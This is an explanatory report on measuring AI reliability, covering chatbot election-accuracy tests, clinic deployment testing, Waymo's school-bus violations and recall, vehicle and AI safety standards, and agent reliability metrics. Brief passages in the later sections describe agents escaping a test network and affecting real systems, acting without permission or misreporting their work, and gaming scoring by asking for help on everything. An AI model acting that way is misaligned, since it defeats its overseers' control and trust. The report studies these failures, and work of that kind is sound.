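Some incidents counted as technical had equally important causes outside the model. At a school near Baltimore, an AI system mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The coders recorded a reliability failure, but the paper attributes the severity to the procedure, which had no step for a person to confirm the alarm. Cases like this make the categories hard to separate. Agreement between two coders, corrected for chance, was only 0.67, and Jiao and colleagues treat the breakdown as provisional.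 The breakdown supports the modest claim that many reported harms involve more than the model, but its exact shares mean little.

de Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, started from 1,256 incidents in the AI Incident Database. A language model identified 286 that had happened at work, and 214 of these involved tasks on which the researchers had survey data. They had asked 202 workers what an AI system for each task should be like, using 12 pairs of opposite traits such as "imaginative" and "practical". The language model then judged which traits the AI had shown and whether the incident would still have happened with the opposite trait. By this method, 179 incidents (83.6%) came from a mismatch with what workers wanted.

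That figure is probably too high, because the language model made its judgement after the event. Once an AI tool has invented a court case, it looks "imaginative", and it is easy to conclude that lawyers would have preferred "practical". The most common mismatch was an AI that was "basic" when workers wanted "precise", which could describe almost any error. Two human reviewers largely agreed with the language model's answers, but they read the same news reports with the same hindsight.

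The study also attributes 73.6% of the mismatched tasks to developers, although its counts (293 of 378) give 77.5%. The attribution is weak either way, because it rests on the preferences of 197 surveyed developers, and the study does not establish that any of them built the systems involved.

Amazon's system for managing delivery drivers based dismissal decisions largely on punctuality and penalised drivers for delays caused by traffic and bad weather. The software could have scored very well on a test of whether it measured lateness correctly. Finding the fault required asking what a manager needs to know before dismissing someone.

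### The chatbots and the midterms

A test of chatbots before the US elections in November 2026 shows how much results depend on which version of a product the testers reach. The consultancy Dewey Square Group put real voters' questions to seven AI products for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that in October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for instance about a deadline. Claude was wrong about one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten.

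Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The objection is fair in principle, since the sycophancy comparison found large differences between the same models on websites and through developer interfaces. But the non-profit says it got comparable results on Claude's website, so any missing safeguards probably explain little of the error rate.

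Safeguards can also be missing on a route that no outside tester uses. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month gap in filtering. A test of the public product could not have found it, because the filters were off only in exchanges with Anthropic's contractors.

Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a Forum AI study in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained at least one factual error. That study came out in May, covered four chatbots instead of seven products, and used different questions, so the gap between 36% and 13.9% does not mean that chatbots improved over the summer.

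A product can change during a test. States United's *AI and Elections* reports that Google's AI began replacing written summaries with lists of links around 2 February 2026, while researchers were still collecting answers. An average over the whole period would not have accurately described the product either before or after the change.

All these tests measured answers, but to find out how many voters received bad ones, researchers also need to know what people ask. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude, or 5,100 per million, concerned elections or voting. If one in ten of those asked how to vote and a third of the answers were wrong, 170 conversations per million would have included a wrong answer. Some users would have checked the answer elsewhere, but neither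 Anthropic's count nor the accuracy tests measure how many.

Researchers can study that last step directly. In *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, the UK AI Security Institute asked whether people in Britain used AI to learn about politics and tested how doing so affected their knowledge of key issues. This human interaction test measures something much closer to the harm people worry about than an error rate does.

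### The case for testing the model

The clinic should still run model tests, because they are much faster and easy to repeat. A computer can run 10,000 old messages through the assistant overnight, whereas planting 50 takes a month. When the company releases an update, it can run the same messages again and compare the two versions. A clinic choosing between three suppliers can also test all of them on the same messages.

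A model test also locates the fault. If an urgent message waits for two days, the cause could be the label, the screen, the nurse or the staffing. If the assistant mislabels that message when tested alone, the company knows to look at the assistant. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that developers use such results throughout their work to improve a system step by step.

Most importantly, testers can run these tests before release, when no patient can be harmed. They can also focus on rare and dangerous cases. If the clinic receives two messages a year from people having a heart attack, a six-month field study would include about one. A tester can write 500 such messages, in different words and languages, and might find that the assistant misses those that mention jaw pain but not chest pain.

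Critics of benchmarks sometimes compare a good field study with a poor model test. Model tests would reveal many of the failures blamed on deployment if they used longer conversations, specified who the user was and accessed the product the way the public does. These changes cost far less than a field study. A bad enough result on a model test also makes a field study unnecessary. If the assistant missed 40% of heart attacks in written examples, the clinic could reject it without involving any nurses.

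But testing the deployment can show how the nurses react to a label or that the office is empty at 18:05, which even a perfect set of test messages cannot.

| Question for the clinic | Test that can answer it |
|---|---|
| Is the new version worse than the old one on the same messages? | Model test |
| Which symptoms does the assistant miss? | Model test |
| Does seeing a label change a nurse's judgement? | Experiment with and without labels |
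| How many wrong labels do nurses catch in normal work? | Seeded errors |
| Does anyone notice if the assistant stops? | Fault injection |
| Which combinations of working parts could harm a patient? | STPA |
| Do some groups of patients wait longer? | Monitoring of waiting times |
| Do fewer patients come to serious harm? | Staged introduction, with similar clinics for comparison |

The clinic can use the cheaper tests to decide where it needs the expensive ones. If the model test shows that nearly all errors involve vague messages, most of the planted messages should be vague. If STPA reveals the evening gap, the clinic can fix it at once without running a field study.

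### Cost and responsibility

Field studies are slow because they need many cases. Suppose the clinic redesigns the nurses' screen and hopes to raise the catch rate from 70% to 80%. By the same formula as for comparing two versions of Claude, it needs

*n* = 7.85 × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.20) / 0.10² ≈ 290

planted errors for each screen, or 580 in total. At 50 a month, that takes almost a year. The company will probably have updated the assistant by then, and the result will describe a system that the clinic no longer uses.

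A company with 100 client clinics could collect the same number in a month if each clinic planted six messages. The combined result would show whether the new screen helps on average. It could not identify a clinic where the nurses catch almost nothing, so each clinic would still occasionally need a larger test.

This cooperation requires somebody to take responsibility for the whole deployment, but usually nobody has to. The company can test the model but has no authority over the nurses. Their clinic can test them, but it may not know when the model changes. After an accident, the company and the clinic can blame each other or the nurse who left the label unchanged. Kroll and colleagues borrow the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who is blamed when a system they could barely control fails. In 2018 an Uber test car failed to recognise a woman with a bicycle and killed her. Prosecutors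 charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, although the automated system had failed too.

Jiao and colleagues would assign developers the duties that concern the model in general, and deployers the duties that depend on the setting. They take this division from other work on governance because their data do not identify who built or deployed each system. The division is sensible, but it leaves out how the two sets of duties connect. For the clinic, a contract could require the company to announce every update and supply realistic test messages, and require the clinic to plant them and send back the results.

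Somebody also needs the power to act on a bad result. Kroll and colleagues argue that permission to raise a concern achieves little unless the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat that concern as decisive. Before planting any errors, the clinic could decide to suspend the assistant if nurses catch fewer than 30 of the 50. This rule would suspend the assistant needlessly about 5% of the time if the nurses' true catch rate is 70%, and would suspend it about 90% of the time if the true rate is only 50%. Fifty planted errors are therefore enough to reveal a review that has largely stopped working, although they are too few to compare two screens.

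## Reliability standards for whole systems

The clinic had to set its own pass mark for the nurses' review because no published standard gives one. Companies that build driverless cars have more guidance, because engineers have written standards for parts that break, for designs that cause harm even when every part works, and for the evidence a company should hold before and after it puts a car on the road.

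### Three standards for driverless cars

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in a car's electronics and software. Engineers list the dangerous events a fault could cause and rate each one by how badly it could hurt people, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily someone could still avoid an accident. Together, the ratings give the event a level from A to D, and a higher level requires stricter development and testing. Steering that locks at motorway speed would normally be a D. For random hardware failures that lead to a D-level event, the target is fewer than one in 100 million hours of operation. A fleet of 3,000 cars driving 12 hours a day would need more than seven years to cover that many hours. Software doesn't wear out at random, so the standard prescribes methods for developing and testing it and sets no failure rate.

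A car can also crash while every part works, for instance because its vision system can't distinguish a white lorry from bright sky. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such failures. Engineers following the standard sort driving situations by whether the situations are known and whether the car handles them safely. They redesign the car to deal with known dangers and test it in varied conditions to find unknown ones, until the remaining risk is acceptable. The company decides what risk is acceptable and has to keep looking for new dangers after release.

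UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. One claim might be that the car stays stopped for school buses, supported by tests with different buses, streets and weather. The company also has to choose *safety performance indicators*, which it measures on the road to check whether each claim still holds. An obvious indicator for school buses is the number of illegal passes per thousand stopped buses the cars meet. If the number goes above its limit, the claim is false and the company has to find out why. UL 4600 requires an independent assessment of the safety case but lets the company set the limits.

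### The cameras on Austin's school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. To catch those who don't, the Austin school district put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024. The cameras now record just over 7,000 illegal passes a year, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

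Some of those passes were by Waymo's driverless taxis. The district's bus drivers had not reported any of them. Its assistant police chief explained in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that staff checked their footage only after a similar case in Atlanta, where an empty Waymo car had driven around a stopped bus while children were getting off. They found 19 passes between 19 August and 14 November 2025. Under a city ordinance, the ticket for each violation is posted to the car's registered owner, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, and for these cars the owner is Waymo. The district therefore already had the evidence, but its system was built to fine individual drivers, and Waymo's number plates were mixed in with thousands of others.

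The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, also learned of the problem from the news. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) states that it opened its investigation after a media report about an incident in Atlanta. NHTSA considered earlier incidents very likely, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week at the time.

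Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the failure to a change in how the driving software predicted the movements of other road users. The change came in a release dated 20 August, which Waymo had installed widely by mid-September. The software had long included a feature that kept cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the change, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the road. Phil Koopman, an engineer who led the drafting of UL 4600, points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that a bus doesn't move until it has closed its door and switched off its signals, so the car had no reason to make room.

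No part had broken, and each feature had a sensible purpose. The fault therefore fits ISO 21448 better than ISO 26262, and it resembles the failure of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software misread a normal signal from working legs. Testing the new predictions alone could easily have missed the fault, because the harm came from how an older feature used them.

Waymo evidently had something like a UL 4600 indicator. Its field monitoring detected a car that passed a bus on 22 September, and in October engineers found the cause while analysing a rise in such events. That is fairly quick for a diffuse failure. But the report doesn't give the day in October, so we can't tell whether the analysis began before NHTSA opened its investigation on the 17th. Koopman argues that Waymo reacted only when public pressure started.

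Waymo linked 12 tickets to the fault, while the district counted 19 passes over the same autumn. At least seven of those passes therefore either had another cause or led to no ticket that Waymo linked to the fault.

### Whether the repair worked

Waymo updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. On 10 December it formally recalled 3,067 vehicles, which meant reporting the repair it had already made. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses.

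Austin ISD disagreed. Its letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road during the school run, which Waymo refused to do. The letter cited five passes of school buses since 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that updates were in place. These are weaker evidence than the letter suggests, because all five happened by 14 November, when some cars were still waiting for the update.

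Later violations are harder to explain away. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for four hours of tests, and two or three more violations followed. By mid-January the total had reached 24, an increase of five in nearly nine weeks. The rate before the update was about 1.5 a week. If schools were open for six of the nine weeks, the old rate would have produced about nine violations, with about a 12% chance of five or fewer. The update may have reduced the violations, but it did not end them.

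At least one of the later passes had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the regulator, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, a Waymo car with nobody inside was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on an Austin street. Its software sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus, and there were no crashes.

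The recall had changed how the software weighed blocking a bus against staying put, so it could not have prevented a wrong answer from a human assistant. The NTSB has not yet explained why the assistant gave that answer. A safety case for the driving software alone would leave out the assistant, what they could see and how long they had to decide, but an STPA diagram would include all three.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had fixed the defect. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents known to the agency happened after Waymo had finished the update. This may be only because the period after the update was longer or the cars drove more miles in it. NHTSA treats the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA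 Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), so outsiders can't calculate a rate for either period.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". That period includes about twenty school weeks, so at one illegal pass a week, Austin's cameras alone would have recorded about twenty. If the claim is complete, it is good evidence that later changes worked, although a car can pass a school bus illegally without receiving a citation.

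Waymo's comparison with human drivers is harder to check. At 1.5 illegal passes a week over a 36-week school year, its cars would commit 54 of the roughly 7,000 total, or about 0.8%. They did better than the average driver only if they made up more than 0.8% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. In December 2025 NHTSA asked Waymo how many stopped school buses each of its cars had encountered, which is the figure needed for this comparison.

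### What a good crash record leaves out

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 270 million miles without a human driver. In the five cities it analysed, Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries. It estimates 841 fewer injury crashes in total, which implies about 185 where human drivers would have had about 1,025. Quartz (2026) notes that the research behind an earlier version of these figures had been peer-reviewed, and that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

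This is strong evidence that the cars are much safer than human drivers overall. It also makes Waymo's refusal to suspend service more reasonable, because during a suspension some passengers would have travelled with human drivers instead. But a total for all crashes is very weak evidence about the risk of one rare manoeuvre. According to Waymo's recall report, no collisions had occurred. If the evidence for this is the 12 ticketed passes, it is compatible with a true collision risk as high as 22% per pass.

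Federal reporting rules have a similar gap. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, leaving her with minor injuries according to Education Week (2026). The company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later. But the order does not cover illegally passing a bus without hitting anyone, so the regulator depended on journalists and a school district's cameras to learn of such violations.

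California collects one kind of event short of a crash. Companies that test automated cars there report every *disengagement*, when a car leaves autonomous mode, and how many miles they have driven. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, used 479 of these events from 2017 to 2019 to estimate whether four companies were improving. Their model for the expected number of disengagements in month *t* is

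expected events = miles driven × *e*^(α + β*t*),

so a negative β means fewer events per mile as time passes. For Waymo, β was −0.021, a fall of about 2% a month. The usual standard error was 0.011, which makes the fall look nearly significant. But Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as the model assumes, and the corrected standard error was 0.016, so the improvement could easily be chance. Two of the other companies, Cruise and Pony AI, did improve. An analyst who had only the number of events, without the miles, would also have ranked the four companies differently.

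### Standards for other kinds of AI

Most standards for AI outside vehicles describe how an organisation should work and leave the required performance to the organisation.

The main document in the United States is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. A company following it would decide who is responsible, describe where people will use the system, test and monitor it, and act on the results. In 2026 NIST added a draft, TEVV-Athlon, which Pan and colleagues describe as a four-stage method: setting objectives, building tests for the particular context, taking the measurements and questioning the evidence. NIST's other 2026 work, on monitoring AI systems after release, mostly describes unsolved problems.

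ISO/IEC 42001 is the standard a company is most likely to advertise, because an outside auditor can certify that the company meets it. The auditor checks the company's management system, including whether the company assesses risks, assigns responsibilities, audits itself and corrects problems. The certificate does not show how often the company's AI is wrong.

Functional safety engineers, who work on brakes, reactors and factory machines, ask whether AI may perform a safety function. ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. In the first, engineers can apply existing safety standards. In the second, they can't fully apply those standards, but they can name the properties the system needs and ways to achieve them. In the third, nobody yet knows what would be enough. A large language model whose job was to stop a machine before it hurt someone would probably belong in the third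 class. A sensible designer would give that job to something simpler, such as a fixed limit switch that the model cannot override.

The European standards matter most legally, because a company that follows one listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the matching requirement of the AI Act. The Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness in high-risk systems, and providers must declare the accuracy of their product. It sets no single figure, which would make little sense for uses as different as exam marking and border control. The European standards committees missed their original deadline of April 2025, and the lack of standards was a main argument for postponing the high-risk rules.

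| Document | Does it set a performance threshold? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Yes for random hardware failures, no for software | Second edition, 2018 |
| ISO 21448 | No; the company sets its own | Published 2022 |
| UL 4600 | No; the company sets limits for its indicators | Third edition, 2023 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | No | Voluntary, published 2023 |
| NIST TEVV-Athlon | No | First public draft, 2026 |
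| ISO/IEC 42001 | No | Published 2023; auditors can certify companies |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | No; guidance only | Published 2024; a specification with requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to follow |
| European standards for the AI Act | No general threshold | First draft opened for public comment in October 2025; committees aimed to finish the main ones by the end of 2026 |

### Measuring the reliability of models and agents

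Before setting a reliability threshold, a regulator or customer would have to decide what to measure. Benchmarks usually report how often a model succeeds on one try. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, which Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues published in early 2026, proposes measuring four other properties: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. It reports tests of more than a dozen models, in which reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Newer models have since replaced those, so the finding may not describe current agents, but the four measures still apply.

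*Consistency* means getting the same result when an agent repeats a task. A strict measure counts a task as passed only if all *k* tries succeed. If the tries are independent, their chances multiply, as they do for the steps of a long task. Suppose two agents both score 90% on single tries. One always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth, so its score over five tries is still 90%. The other has a 90% chance on every task, and its score falls to

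0.9⁵ ≈ 59%.

The first agent is easier to work with, because its user can learn which tasks to keep away from it.

Testers can easily overestimate this score. If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs of a task, those runs can form 252 different groups of five, of which 56 contain only successes, so the estimate is 22%. This is better than calculating 0.8⁵, which gives 33%. That shortcut is too high on average because it treats the success rate from a lucky set of ten runs as the agent's true success rate.

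Even a very high score on single tries can fall under the strict measure. Suppose a model is right 97% of the time. If all the questions are equally hard for it and its tries are independent, it will answer only about 86% of them correctly five times in a row. A benchmark with one try per question would show only the 97%.

*Robustness* is how well an agent copes with changes that should not matter, such as a reworded request or a different date format, and with ordinary problems, such as a tool that takes too long to respond. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which Tan and colleagues disrupted agents' network connections and found that reliability depended on the software around the model as well as on the model. A company can therefore build a fragile agent from a model with good robustness scores.

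*Predictability* is how well an agent's confidence indicates whether it is right. It has two parts, *calibration* and *discrimination*. An agent that claims 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated. But a reviewer who has time to check only one answer in ten can't use that confidence to choose which to check, because it is the same for right and wrong answers. The reviewer needs discrimination, which means lower confidence on wrong answers than on right ones. Plausible failures are often confident, so good calibration on average is little protection against them.

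For safety, the severity of errors matters as much as their number. Pan and colleagues use the approximation

risk ≈ probability of a violation × average severity of a violation.

Suppose one agent makes a €10 mistake in 1% of its runs, and another makes a €10,000 mistake in 0.01%. The first costs 10 cents per run on average and the second €1, although the second goes wrong a hundred times less often. The second agent's mistake is also harder to find, because testers would need about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, compared with about 300 for the first.

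Pan and colleagues add two measures for agents that act on the outside world or keep a memory. *Recoverability* is how long people take to detect, stop and reverse a failure. *Governability* is whether anyone can audit and limit the agent's decisions over time. These measures matter most for diffuse failures, but ordinary benchmarks rarely include either.

Pan and colleagues also want testers to check an agent's reasoning. They count a correct answer that follows from invalid reasoning as a failure, and stopping to ask a person for help as a success. The rule on asking for help is a useful change from benchmarks that score such requests as zero, although an agent could then score well by asking about everything. The rule on reasoning is harder to apply because, as they acknowledge, a model can write a convincing explanation after reaching its answer in some other way.

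### Four levels of failure

Pan and colleagues divide failures into four levels to find out where an AI system can fail. Level 1 is a technical component, such as a model that predicts wrongly or a search that returns an outdated document. Level 2 is the loop in which an agent plans, acts and checks its work, which can fail if the agent skips a check or retries endlessly. Level 3 is the agent's conduct, where failures include acting without permission or misreporting what it did. Level 4 is the network of agents and the people who oversee it.

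One event can involve failures at all four levels. In some recent security tests, an agent found a route out of the test network, kept going after it should have stopped, and affected real systems, while oversight of the test was too weak. Fixing only the route out would leave the other three problems in place. Each level has its own typical repairs. A better model might fix a Level 1 failure, for instance, but an agent with too many permissions needs some of them removed.

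The scheme accounts less well for people who use or check an AI system. Pan and colleagues place Deloitte's Australian report mainly at Level 1, as a failure to establish where its references came from. This classification explains why the references were false but not why nobody at the firm caught them. The remote assistant's answer of "No" in Austin is also hard to place. It fits Level 2 best, but the agent did stop and ask, as a Level 2 control is supposed to make it do. Their longer list of causes includes automation bias and unclear routes for raising a concern, so a team could add reviewers to the diagram.

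The paper's three worked cases use the Californian disengagements, a laboratory test of an image or data classifier, and a simulation of how errors spread through a perception system. None involves a language model agent. The statistics will probably transfer to agents, but no one has tested whether the four levels help people find failures in them sooner.

### Paperwork, updates and open-ended use

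Critics of certification worry that companies will produce documents without making their systems safer, as happened with Britain's Nimrod patrol aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its operators had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and treated it as paperwork. A proper analysis might have found the danger before the fire.

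Certificates for AI companies have the same limit. Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification in January 2025, seven months before the first of the two periods of degraded Claude answers. A well-run management system can still miss a server fault, so the degraded answers did not make the certificate false, but the certificate did not guarantee the quality of answers.

Indicators from live use are the best protection against an empty safety case, because they can contradict it. For example, 24 videos of illegal passes are enough to refute a long argument that cars stay stopped for school buses. This works only if someone outside the company can see the numbers, so regulators could require companies to publish a few indicators together with the amount of use, such as illegal passes per thousand buses encountered. Rivals and journalists would sometimes misread the figures, as companies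 would object, but the public now has to judge from tickets and leaked or requested documents, which are easier to misread.

Standards change slowly, while AI products change every few weeks. ISO 26262 has had two editions since 2011, and OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. A standard that prescribes a method doesn't need a new edition for every product update, but the evidence that a product meets the standard does have to stay current. Pan and colleagues propose a *reliability case*, a written argument whose evidence expires when the model, the documents it searches or its tools change. If a company updates its product every month and a full set of tests takes six weeks, its evidence will never be current.

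Under these standards, developers record each change and retest the parts it affects. This is practical, but it depends on knowing which parts those are. When Waymo changed how its software predicted other road users' movements, the change impaired a feature for making way for buses. An engineer listing the affected parts could easily have left out the handling of school buses. A company can reduce this risk by running the same short set of tests after every update, whatever the update was for. Waymo's set would now surely include a test with a stopped school bus.

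The lack of fixed operating conditions is the most difficult problem. All three vehicle standards assume that engineers can describe where and how people will use the product. Waymo can do this better than most because it chooses its cities and maps the streets, but its cars still handle some situations badly. In June 2026 Waymo decided on a recall because cars had entered closed work zones on freeways. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had since recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles for driving into closed freeway lanes and failing to stay stopped for police hand signals.

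People may use a chatbot for a poem, a tax return or a question about medication, and its maker doesn't know in advance which tasks they will bring. A standard for the chatbot as a whole would have to cover nearly everything people use it for. A standard for a particular deployment is much more workable. For example, a clinic can state that its assistant labels messages from adult patients in two languages while nurses are on duty, and can measure whether that remains true.

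People who use a general assistant at home have no clinic to do this for them. Its developer could still make narrower claims, such as a minimum share of safe answers in long conversations about suicide, and check them with a test before each release and an indicator afterwards. OpenAI already measures something close to this, but it chooses the test and the pass mark itself. An independent body could choose both instead. The claims would still cover only the dangers that somebody had thought to list. ISO 21448 calls for companies to keep searching for others, but nobody knows how to tell when that search has gone far enough for a product that people can use for almost anything.
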